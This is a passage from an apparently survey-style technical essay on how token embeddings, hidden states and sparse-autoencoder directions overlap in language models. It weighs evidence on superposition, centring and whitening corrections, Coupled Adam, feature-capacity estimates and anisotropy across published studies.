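"December" alone could produce a false reading of "Christmas", so the network also learned a negative bias that suppresses "Christmas" when only words that usually appear with it are present. Both strategies also appear across the vocabulary. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words to an R² of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU to reach that level.

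Longer blocks of text strengthened the effect because they make word correlations more pronounced. A small transformer also developed clusters and a circle of months, but its task was to report which words had already appeared, which is much closer to the bag-of-words task than to predicting the next token. Prieto and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for the clusters of related features found in language models with sparse autoencoders. Some of that clustering may come from the autoencoders themselves. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that a sparse autoencoder with fewer entries than there are true features mixes correlated features, which would make their directions look more aligned than they are.

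### Alignment that reflects meaning

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) makes the case for useful overlap in actual language models. It defines 28 directions in the token embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models, one for each scale such as kind–cruel or soft–hard. Each direction is the average of the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The positions of 301 words along these directions had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people.

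The directions overlap much as the human ratings do. The cosine between two directions had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly people's ratings on the two scales were correlated. Many pairs have cosines below 0.05, but many others are between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in the 12-billion-parameter model, which has 3,840 dimensions, would typically give 0.016. The first three principal components held 40 to 55 per cent of the variance across the 28 scales, compared with 11 per cent if the scales were independent. Whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, reduced the match with human ratings by about 20 per cent. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlap reflects meaning and that removing it distorts the concepts. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

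They also measured the effects of deliberately changing one of these properties. They moved a word's embedding along one direction by 35 per cent of its length, restored the original length, and tested which of two antonyms from another scale the model associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". Across pairs of scales, these off-target effects grew in proportion to the cosine. For the most closely aligned pairs, they averaged 10 percentage points in the smallest model and were smaller but still clear in the larger two.

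The interference formula predicts this, since a step of size δ along one direction changes the reading along another by δ times their cosine. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives a matching bound for a simplified model with a linear readout. For an intervention that changes one feature by δ, the bound on the output error includes a term proportional to δ² times the mean squared cosine between features. A lower effective dimension therefore weakens the guarantee for interventions as well as for readings.

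The overlap between the measured directions does not prove that the model's underlying features overlap. "Kind" is positive and "cruel" is negative, so the difference between their embeddings probably contains a good–bad component as well as one specific to kindness. Two directions that share the good–bad component can overlap even if their components do not overlap with each other, and moving a word along one direction would also move it along the other. The experiment does show that steering a model along directions built from antonyms has predictable side effects. Those effects may not be errors, because people who find something beautiful may also tend to rate it as kind.

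### What happens to Christmas in July

Overlap that helps a model with familiar combinations of features can hurt it with unfamiliar ones. Vompa raises this objection to the results of Prieto and colleagues, giving the example that a model may need to recognise "Christmas in July" without help from "December". The aligned pair of features above has this weakness. When one feature occurs without the other, both read 0.5, and the hidden state doesn't show which is present.

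The bag-of-words experiments provide the most direct evidence. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that the negative bias needed to prevent false readings weakens the reconstruction of "Christmas" in unusual contexts. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, other weather terms improved the reconstruction in every held-out sample, but the network could not reconstruct the word without the words that usually appear with it. Training minimises the average error over real text, where such cases are rare, so it does little to correct these errors.

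A theorem about learned probes gives a more general reason to expect the problem. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider inputs described by several two-valued concepts. They require linear probes trained on a small set of concept combinations to work on all the others, and to give the same predictions whichever permitted training set they were trained on. Under standard training, probes can meet both requirements only if each concept adds a fixed vector to the representation and the directions for different concepts are perpendicular.

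Training can miss a good probe even when one exists, so this is consistent with Garg and colleagues, who read "cat" and "happy" perfectly at a cosine of 0.8. Suppose the training examples are a cat, a happy cat and something that is neither, at (1, 0), (1.8, 0.6) and (0, 0). Standard training converges to the probe with the widest margin, which for "cat" is (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.5. Something happy that isn't a cat then reads 0.8 and counts as a cat. The probe (1, −4/3) would have classified it correctly, but the training examples included nothing happy that wasn't a cat. If the two directions were perpendicular, the widest-margin probe would have read 0 for the same input.

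The theorem has a strict requirement that every training set produce identical predictions, and real models meet its conditions only partly. In image models, Uselis and colleagues found average cosines of 0.09 to 0.12 between the directions of different concepts, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. Models whose representations were closer to a sum of one vector per concept were more accurate on unseen combinations. However, this correlation is between accuracy and additivity, so it does not isolate the effect of perpendicular directions.

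The closest evidence for language models is from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*. They measured each concept's direction from examples, scored combinations of concepts by how much their directions overlapped, and used the score to predict where a model would fail, without running it on the combined input. They first trained small models on between 4 and 80 per cent of the distinct commands in an artificial set, such as "jump left twice". Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the most overlap and rose almost steadily as they included commands with less. In large language models, overlap also predicted errors on questions that require two linked facts and on facts requested in another language. To measure overlap for facts requested in Spanish, for example, they compared the representation of an English phrase such as "the capital of Spain is" with directions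 typical of Spanish text.

These results support the objection, but they are correlations. Concepts with similar directions may be hard to combine for some other reason, such as a shortage of training examples. Lu and colleagues also had to subtract the average of each large cluster of hidden states before measuring angles, because differences between types of prompt would otherwise have dominated them.

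A hidden state may still hold the information about a new combination of features even when a readout gets it wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained readouts on artificial data that left out certain combinations of features, then tested them on those combinations. With up to 500 features, linear probes were right 83 per cent of the time. A joint decoder that learned the feature directions from the data reached 92 per cent, and one given the true directions reached about 97 per cent. The researchers varied the number of features, the sparsity and the amount of data, but not how closely features that occur together were aligned. They also point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so the effect of alignment on reading a phrase like "Christmas in July" remains unmeasured in a real language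 model.

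## Deciding whether to make embeddings more orthogonal

If a model's embeddings are more crowded than random vectors, researchers can leave them alone, correct a copy for analysis, or train the next model differently. Correcting a copy takes little compute and often makes the embeddings easier to search or probe. The case for changing training is narrower, and its best-supported benefit is numerical stability. Experiments so far have measured loss, accuracy and word similarity, but not how many features a model can store.

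### Reasons to leave a trained model alone

Training fits a model's later layers to its embeddings, so editing the input embeddings afterwards can damage the model. If the smallest GPT-2's embeddings were each scaled to length one, centring them would subtract their mean, a vector of length 0.52, from every embedding. The later layers would then receive inputs unlike any in training.

The output vectors of an untied model are an exception. Subtracting their average μ from each of them lowers every token's score by the same amount, the inner product of μ with the final hidden state, and the softmax depends only on differences between scores. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) points out that centring therefore leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged. Adding a huge shared vector to all of them would also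 leave every prediction unchanged, but it would push every cosine towards 1. In a tied model, centring would also shift the input embeddings, which can change the model's predictions.

Other cosines depend on the choice of coordinates too. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final hidden state by the transpose of A's inverse, the scores stay the same but the angles between output vectors can change. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats whitening as one such choice of coordinates. Inside the model, the choice is more limited because normalisation steps and individual neurons operate in the coordinates that training produced.

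Some overlap is also useful, like that between "December" and "Christmas" in the bag-of-words experiments. Shi and colleagues note that whether two features should have separate or aligned directions depends on the training objective as well as on their correlation. A method that pushes all directions apart treats every pair of features the same way.

### Correcting a copy for analysis

The common corrections differ in what they keep:

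| Correction | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Differences and distances between vectors | The shared vector and the original lengths |
| Removing top components | Everything outside the removed directions | Everything along them |
| Whitening | Linear relations, and the option of reversing the step | The original angles, distances and relative sizes of directions |

Centring is the mildest. It does not affect directions built from differences, such as those that Kozlowski and colleagues computed from pairs of antonyms.

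Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed a stronger correction for older word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which typically have 300 dimensions. They found that the average vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector, and that about ten directions dominated the remaining variation. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Subtract the average vector from every word vector.
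2. Find the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the centred vectors vary most.
3. Remove each vector's part along the top d/100 or so of these components.

This meant removing three components from word2vec and two from GloVe. The top two components largely tracked word frequency, so removing them lost little information about meaning. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity rose in 13 of 14 comparisons, by 1.7 points out of 100 on average. Word analogies improved by only 0.4 per cent, probably because they use differences between vectors, which already cancel much of what the vectors share. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the same rule would remove about 40 directions. Some of these may carry meaning, so it would help to list the tokens with the largest coordinates along each direction before removing any.

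Whitening keeps every direction but rescales them all to have equal variance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and μ is their mean, whitening replaces each vector v with Σ^(−1/2)(v − μ). In the earlier example, one direction of 4,096 carried 10 per cent of every vector's squared length, with half the tokens on each side. Removing that direction would erase the information about which side each token was on. Whitening would shrink the coordinate along it about 21-fold relative to the others but keep its sign.

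*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) explains that versions of whitening differ only by a rotation, so they all give the same inner products. It also notes that whitening cannot even out structure beyond the mean and covariance. Small clusters can survive, and identical vectors stay identical. Whitening also stretches the weakest directions most, and these may contain mostly noise. Whitened vectors have an effective dimension of exactly d whatever model they came from, so this figure is not evidence that the model's own embeddings are quasi-orthogonal.

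### Weighting by frequency and whitening hidden states

An ordinary average over the vocabulary counts "the" no more than a word that occurs once in millions. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, instead weighted each word by its frequency when computing the mean and covariance. They tested the result by comparing similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human judgements, using GloVe vectors:

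| Treatment of GloVe vectors | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2 |
| Centring, unweighted | 45.2 |
| Centring, weighted by frequency | 52.3 |
| All-but-the-Top | 54.3 |
| Whitening, unweighted | 52.2 |
| Whitening, weighted by frequency | 66.9 |

Unweighted centring made the scores slightly worse. Across several sets of word vectors, the task score had a correlation of 0.83 with a frequency-weighted measure of evenness, but only 0.04 with the average cosine. These were fixed word vectors, not embeddings from a large language model, but the result is a reason not to treat a lower average cosine as an improvement in itself.

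For output vectors, whitening can preserve the scores. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes Park and colleagues' causal inner product, which multiplies hidden-state directions by Σ^(1/2), where Σ is the covariance of the token matrix. If we also multiply the centred token vectors by Σ^(−1/2), the two factors cancel in every inner product. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on an unwhitened unembedding found no meaningful features, a judgement based on examples of the words that activated each feature.

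Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened hidden states from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before training sparse autoencoders, then reversed the whitening after reconstruction. One autoencoder design used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty, and the other, Top-K, kept a fixed number of features active. In both, the accuracy of classifying text from a single learned feature rose from about 0.76 to 0.81, while the share of variance explained fell by about 0.04. Whitening also raised the ReLU design's score for removing spurious correlations from 0.18 to 0.27, but the Top-K design scored 0.31 without whitening and did not improve with it. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction may have worsened because the autoencoders used capacity on noisy directions.

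### Untying, penalties and centred outputs

Untying the input and output embeddings is the simplest change to training, and it stops output gradients from acting directly on the input embeddings. However, the second matrix adds many parameters for a small model, about 262 million with 128,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. Untying also doesn't fix the output matrix. In the untied models that Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg trained without a correction, the average output vector still grew long at high learning rates.

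A second approach adds a penalty to the training loss. Gao and colleagues, who named the representation degeneration problem, penalised the cosines between embeddings. A penalty on the average cosine acts only on the shared direction, not on tight clusters. A penalty on squared cosines would also spread out the clusters, but it would push "cat" away from "Cat", and keeping these two close is useful because they are used in similar ways.

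Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg tested two ways to centre the output vectors during training. One subtracts the average after every step, and the other adds a small penalty on the average's squared length. They wanted to prevent scores from growing so large that rounding errors disrupt training. For example, if one token scores 128.5 and ten others score 128, the first should have a probability of 0.142, but it gets 0.091 if low-precision arithmetic rounds its score to 128.

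They trained tied and untied models with 16 million to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. For the largest untied model, the test loss exceeded its best value by 0.41 on average across the learning rates. Centring after each step reduced this excess to 0.06, and the penalty gave a similar result. Soft-capping, which limits the size of the scores without centring the embeddings, reduced it to 0.07. Centring is therefore one good way, among others, to stabilise training at high learning rates.

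### Changing the optimiser

The softmax gradient pushes every incorrect token's output vector away from the hidden state. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) argues that this push cannot by itself move the average vector. If the correct token has a probability of 0.3, the gradient pulls its vector towards the hidden state with weight 0.7 and pushes all the other tokens' vectors away with weights that add up to 0.7. Under plain gradient descent these changes cancel, so the average does not change.

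Most language models are trained with a different optimiser, Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the square root of its second moment, a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's second moment is roughly proportional to its frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam therefore scales its gradients up about 100 times as much. The pushes on rare tokens then outweigh the pull on the correct one, and the average vector drifts. Coupled Adam restores the cancellation by using the average second moment over the vocabulary for every token vector. All other parameters still use standard Adam.

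They first trained models of 125 million to 760 million parameters, three times for each setting. With standard Adam, the average vector was 63 to 82 per cent as long as a typical embedding, and with Coupled Adam it was at most 3 per cent as long. At the largest data size, 20 billion tokens, the test loss fell by 0.03 to 0.06. Larger models gave less clear results. Each cell below gives the value for standard Adam, then for Coupled Adam:

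| Parameters, training tokens | Test loss | Benchmark accuracy | Relative length of average vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | 2.433, 2.448 | 0.402, 0.396 | 0.45, 0.03 |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | 2.257, 2.273 | 0.451, 0.441 | 0.40, 0.06 |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | 2.278, 2.277 | 0.446, 0.447 | 0.43, 0.09 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 2.131, 2.129 | 0.490, 0.492 | 0.41, 0.14 |

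Coupled Adam did worse in the first two rows, which use roughly the amount of data that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. With four times as much data it did slightly better, but these are single runs and the differences in loss are only 0.001 and 0.002. The gain in word similarity is more convincing. In the largest run, the average correlation between the embeddings' cosine similarities and human ratings rose from 0.54 to 0.67.

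More isotropic embeddings did not reliably come with lower loss. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the embeddings of the 125-million-parameter model with plain gradient descent and momentum, the embeddings were more isotropic than with Coupled Adam, but the loss was higher at all three data sizes. Coupled Adam also changes how fast the model learns embeddings for rare tokens, so even its clear gains in the small models may not come from making the embeddings more isotropic.

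Coupled Adam's reported isotropy scores need careful interpretation because they are computed from unnormalized vectors. A few long vectors for frequent tokens can balance many short ones for rare tokens, giving an average vector of zero even though most pairs of tokens have a positive cosine. Coupled Adam does make the vectors of frequent tokens longer. Testing for quasi-orthogonality would therefore require scaling each vector to length one and measuring the cosines again.

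### Whether less overlap would lower the loss

A stronger reason to change training would be evidence that overlap between vectors raises a model's loss. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose such a link to explain why wider models predict text better. They used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with m features in d dimensions. The frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, and on average one feature was active at a time.

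They controlled superposition through weight decay. Strong decay shrank many representation vectors to zero, leaving about d features represented. A "negative" decay, which pushed each vector towards length one, kept nearly all m. The two cases gave different losses:

- With about d features represented, the loss came from the ones the network ignored. It followed a power law in d only if the feature frequencies did, and for α above 1 it fell roughly as 1/d^(α−1).
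- With nearly all features represented, the loss came from interference and followed the mean squared overlap. For evenly spread vectors this is about 1/d, so doubling the dimension halves the loss.

In their largest toy models, with 10,240 features, the fitted exponents in the second case were between 0.89 and 1.01 for three quite different frequency distributions. The exponent stayed near 1 unless the frequencies fell steeply, in which case it approached 2(α−1). Liu and colleagues did not solve the toy model mathematically. To explain the steep case, they conjecture that about d²/2 of the most common features get well-separated directions while the rest crowd together.

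They then examined the output heads of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, treating each token as a feature. All the tokens had nonzero vectors, and the mean squared cosine fell roughly as 1/d, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. They also measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

loss = C/d^a + a constant for each model family and collection

The fit gave an exponent a of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models, a family that DeepMind trained to study scaling, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

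The toy experiments show that overlap can produce this kind of scaling. In language models, overlaps and loss both fall at about the right rate as width increases, but it is an inference that the smaller overlaps cause the lower loss. Wider models also have more layers and parameters. In the Chinchilla family, parameter count grows as about d^2.5, so any explanation in which loss falls as the 0.35 power of parameter count predicts nearly the same exponent for width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss and call their mapping from tokens to features naive. Shi and colleagues conclude that the match supports an empirical connection without establishing a mechanism, and suggest testing whether interference predicts how loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

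Liu and colleagues did not centre the output head's vectors before measuring cosines, but a component shared by all of those vectors cannot affect predictions. In the Coupled Adam runs, if the rows were equally long, an average vector with a relative length of 0.41 would limit the effective dimension to about 35, and one of 0.14 would raise that limit to about 2,600. Yet the loss of the largest model changed by only 0.002. If overlap in the output head does drive the loss, it must be the overlap that remains after centring. Even then, there may be little to gain beyond an even spread, since no arrangement of so many vectors has a mean squared cosine far below that of random vectors.

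### Kim's test of the ideal geometry

In *The Ψ Paradox in Extreme Superposition* (ICLR 2026 workshop), Kim tested whether approaching an equiangular tight frame helps a language model, using a score Ψ that equals 1 for such a frame. Kim trained small GPT models on TinyShakespeare, a small Shakespeare dataset, and adjusted the regularisation during training according to Ψ. This lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out text and raised Ψ, though it stayed far from 1.

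A simpler method, projecting each embedding to length one, gave most of the same improvement. It has no settings to tune and no target angles. Rescaling a vector changes none of its cosines, so the projection itself cannot make embeddings more orthogonal, although later training steps may. Kim suggests the main benefit comes from reducing differences in length. This fits the toy model of Liu and colleagues, where a push towards length one kept more features represented. Liu and colleagues also point to nGPT, a design that keeps hidden states and weight vectors at length one and performs better than standard models. None of these results isolates the effect of angles, and Kim's models were tiny.

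### Which purposes justify which change

Comparing embeddings with the random baseline requires leaving them uncorrected. For finding related tokens, centring is a sensible first step, and frequency weights are worth trying when the vectors will represent running text. Whitening is more useful for training sparse autoencoders, provided one also runs the analysis without it and adds a small constant to each variance so that the weakest directions don't dominate. Anyone who edits a hidden state after whitening has to convert the edit back to the model's own coordinates.

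Developers who see training fail at high learning rates have good reason to centre the output vectors or cap the scores. Coupled Adam makes sense if they also want embeddings whose cosines reflect word similarity and plan to train on far more data than is optimal for their computing budget. Untying the input and output embeddings makes sense when the input embeddings need to be independent of the output layer's geometry and the model is large enough that a second matrix adds little to its size.

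There is not yet good reason to make any of these changes in order to store more features. A direct test would train models with the same width, vector lengths and learning rates, varying only how much their centred vectors overlap, and count how many known features a probe can recover from each.

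## Judging whether token embeddings stand in for internal features

Without such a test, estimates of how many features a real model can store have to be based on something easier to measure. Guha uses token embeddings and concludes that Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 4,096 dimensions, has room for about 40 million nearly perpendicular directions. This estimate assumes that a model's features resemble its token embeddings, which is the third link in the argument for superposition. The calculation does not support that assumption, and measurements inside models mostly count against it.

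### From token overlap to feature capacity

Embeddings and features share the d dimensions of the residual stream. Layers read from it by taking inner products with the rows of their weight matrices. Guha reasons that unwanted overlap disturbs these readings in the same way whether it comes from tokens or features. If so, the overlap among unrelated tokens would show how much overlap the model tolerates in general.

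Guha estimates this tolerance as the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines between embeddings, a cutoff meant to separate incidental from meaningful similarity. For Llama 2 7B the cutoff is 0.0645, and Guha's packing formula for optimised vectors gives 40 million directions at that tolerance. The input and output vectors of the 32,000 tokens would take up about 64,000 of them, leaving the rest for features.

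Guha supports using that formula by comparing the model's 32,000 tokens with the mere 277 directions that the formula fitted to random vectors allows at a tolerance of 0.0645. Guha concludes that training has packed the tokens far better than chance would.

### A typical overlap in a formula for the largest

The comparison fails because both formulas describe the largest cosine in a set, and 0.0645 is not the largest cosine among Llama 2's embeddings. If the cosines are roughly normal, more than 11 million of the 512 million pairs exceed 0.0645. Even 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically include a pair with a cosine of 0.094.

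Random vectors would also appear to beat chance on this test. Their mean plus two standard deviations is 2/√d, or 0.031 in 4,096 dimensions. Putting 2/√d into the formula for random vectors gives about four directions in any dimension, even though one can draw any number of random vectors. The gap between 277 and 32,000 is therefore not evidence about the effect of training. Llama 2's tokens score twice as high as random vectors on Guha's statistic, so the data do not show that training packs tokens better than chance.

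The capacity estimate also rises as embeddings become more crowded. For Llama 2 7B, the trained embeddings give an estimate of 40 million directions, while random embeddings of the same shape would give about 86,000. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have 8,192 dimensions, but Guha's formula gives about 8 × 10¹⁵ directions for the first, which has a score of 0.0996, and 44 million for the second, which has a score of 0.0441.

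The cosines between token embeddings don't measure how much interference later layers can handle. Crowding raises them, but so do a shared direction, spelling variants and token frequency. Guha treats Llama 2 70B as an exception and leaves out models that score above 0.2, where the formula gives figures such as 2 × 10²⁰, but the cosines don't measure tolerance in the remaining models either.

Even if the figure of 40 million were correct, it would be the number of directions that fit in the space, not the number of features the model can read. If 40 million features had random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 50 were active, the simplest readout would produce about 120 false detections per input. To keep false detections to one per input, the model could have only about 34 features active at once.

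### What Guha concedes

Guha calls the link between embeddings and features a motivated hypothesis, and the two-standard-deviation cutoff a heuristic. Because capacity depends exponentially on the square of the tolerance, Guha considers the absolute figures unreliable and recommends only comparing them between models. The two 70-billion-parameter models show that these comparisons are unreliable too. Guha also notes that layer normalisation and position encodings may constrain hidden states differently, and that a model may never use the directions that geometry allows.

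A finding in an appendix weakens the argument further. In untied models, a token's input and output vectors are largely perpendicular. The two tables can still be related, and Lopardo and colleagues found that rotating one brings it partly into line with the other. But Guha also found that the cosines within the output table have a noticeably different distribution from those within the input table. Two sets of token vectors in the same model and space can therefore have different overlaps, so sharing a space is evidently not enough to give features the same overlaps as embeddings.

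Guha's other evidence is that researchers have extracted millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than it has dimensions. Guha infers that the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular. That does not follow, because a space can hold any number of directions if some of them are close together.

### Hidden states are far more crowded than embeddings

Guha suggests measuring hidden states as the most direct test of the hypothesis. Researchers had been doing this for years in studies of anisotropy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, credit Ethayarajh with demonstrating anisotropy in language models in 2019.

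Recent measurements are striking. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, sampled 5,000 random pairs of hidden states per layer. They also counted how many principal components were needed to capture 98 per cent of the variance. Their results for six representative models were:

| Model | Mean cosine of hidden states | Components for 98% of variance |
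|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

Qwen3-8B's token embeddings have a mean cosine of 0.017 and an effective dimension of about 1,340, while its hidden states have a mean cosine of 0.99 and an effective dimension of about 1. The embedding values do not predict the hidden-state values.

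Models with the same mean cosine can also differ greatly in how their hidden states vary. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both score 0.99, but once the average is removed, OPT's hidden states vary in thousands of directions, while nearly all the variance in Qwen's lies in two. This can distort other measurements. Holmström and colleagues tested one method that looks for features shared between languages in the high-variance directions. It grouped the multilingual XGLM with OPT, which was trained mainly on English, although XGLM transfers skills between languages much better.

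However, hidden states can be crowded even when features are not, because each hidden state is a sum of features, and a feature that carries little information about the text can dominate the sum. Suppose all features have perpendicular directions, but one is always active with strength 10 while the others together contribute a vector of length 1. Two hidden states that share only the always-active feature would still have a cosine of 0.99.

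### Whether transformers have to be anisotropic

Godey and colleagues argue that anisotropy comes from self-attention, the step that moves information between positions, not just from rare tokens. They found it in models that read characters or bytes, which have no rare word fragments to push away. Every layer of every speech model they tested had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Most convolutional image models, which have no self-attention, had low values.

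They then took an untrained transformer layer and added the same vector to all its inputs. As they lengthened this vector, attention concentrated on fewer tokens. Attention is determined by the inner products of query and key vectors. In training checkpoints of BERT, the average query and average key came to point in the same or opposite directions as attention became more selective. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours selective attention and produces the shared direction as a side effect.

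Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have isotropic representations. They traced this to the final normalisation step, which training had adjusted to spread the vectors out. The strict claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers is therefore wrong. Godey and colleagues had themselves found an image transformer, MiT, that seems to be isotropic.

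The two results may partly concern different places in the model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.8 across layers, excluding the last, for a Pythia model, but only about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models. A model's hidden states can point in similar directions in the middle layers and spread out at the end. These figures compare the last hidden states of different prompts. Comparing tokens within one prompt gives different results because those tokens influence one another.

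Training settings also affect the effective rank, a measure of how many directions are in use. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that larger batches consistently raised the effective rank without reliably improving performance, and that lower weight decay substantially reduced the rank. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) estimated the main concept directions from a model's activations during training and found that the gradients were more concentrated along these than along the same number of control directions. Training apparently keeps strengthening directions that are already prominent, so anisotropy may have several causes.

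Cosines inside a model are best judged against a measured baseline. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measures one for the vectors that successive layers add to Llama's hidden state, which mostly occupy 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between vectors from adjacent layers on different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore a three-sigma event under the measured baseline, but would be more than six-sigma under the random formula.

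### Overlap among sparse-autoencoder directions

The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder is the closest thing to a list of feature directions. Each entry has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction. The decoder vectors are the ones to compare with token embeddings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that encoder vectors have to be roughly perpendicular to typical hidden states, or their features would activate too often, so the angles between encoder vectors reflect this requirement more than the features' content.

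Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared 40 trained matrices with random ones of the same shape. Of these, 24 were autoencoder decoders and 16 were output matrices from the feed-forward blocks of a small language model. They did not use each feature's own vector as its probe, but the best linear probe available. For unit vectors w₁ to wₘ, they computed a number called the leverage of each feature:

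hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₘwₘᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

For the best probe that reads feature i at full strength, the squared overlaps with all the other features sum to 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the leverage of feature i. The leverages always sum to d, so the total interference is smallest when each leverage equals d/m. This minimum matches the average that the Welch argument gives.

Random matrices came within 0.05 per cent of the minimum. All 40 trained matrices exceeded it by more, from 0.55 to 20 per cent, with the largest excess in the middle of Qwen3-8B. Feature directions were therefore arranged slightly worse than random ones. A worst-case measure gave the same result. Once enough features are active, there is some feature that no linear rule can read correctly on every input. The trained matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than the random ones.

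One control gives strong evidence that the unevenness reflects something the model learned, rather than an effect of fitting the autoencoders. Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders on a small model, SmolLM2-135M, and trained others in the same way on a randomly initialised copy. The copy's dictionaries were within 0.65 per cent of the minimum, and in all ten layers they were closer to it than the real model's dictionaries. This evidence comes from only one pair of models.

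A poor arrangement can also be close to the minimum. For example, a dictionary of d perpendicular axes, each copied several times, would reach it exactly.

The measured overlap also depends on the choice of autoencoder. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), standard autoencoders push all their directions apart, while a version that selects features by matching pursuit can keep closely aligned directions, provided they are not active on the same input. Many features also contribute little to the total activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* documents an extreme case in which about 2.5 per cent of the features supplied nearly all of it. An average over all pairs of directions would mostly describe features that the autoencoder seldom uses.

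A direction can even match its target and have no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes decoder vectors that match a target direction but whose encoders almost never select them. In two autoencoders, how well a direction matched correlated at 0.66 with how specific the effect of removing it was.

None of this makes the dictionaries arbitrary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.

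This is good evidence that the method finds something stable, but stable features need not be nearly perpendicular. The theory that Peng and colleagues test requires only half of the restricted isometry property, namely that the map to hidden states must not shrink sparse lists below a fixed fraction γ of their length. For two features with cosine c, the map shrinks a list to √(1 − c) of its length at worst. If γ is 0.3, a cosine as high as 0.91 would meet this requirement.

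### Features that need more than one direction

Some large overlaps are between values of a single feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same for the months. A single direction can't represent a circle, because a circle spans two dimensions.

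They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be separable because they are independent, and dog breeds because they never occur together. To find irreducible features, they grouped autoencoder directions that had high cosines with one another, reconstructed the hidden states from one group at a time, and checked the results for structure. They also altered the hidden states of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

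If an autoencoder gave each day of the week its own direction around an even circle, neighbouring days would have a cosine of 0.62, and days three steps apart would have −0.90. The seven directions would all belong to one feature, whose plane could still be nearly perpendicular to everything else, but someone counting pairwise overlaps would mistake them for seven strongly overlapping features. Engels and colleagues therefore restate the superposition hypothesis in terms of subspaces. Two subspaces are nearly perpendicular at a tolerance δ if no unit vector in one has an inner product larger than δ with any unit vector in the other.

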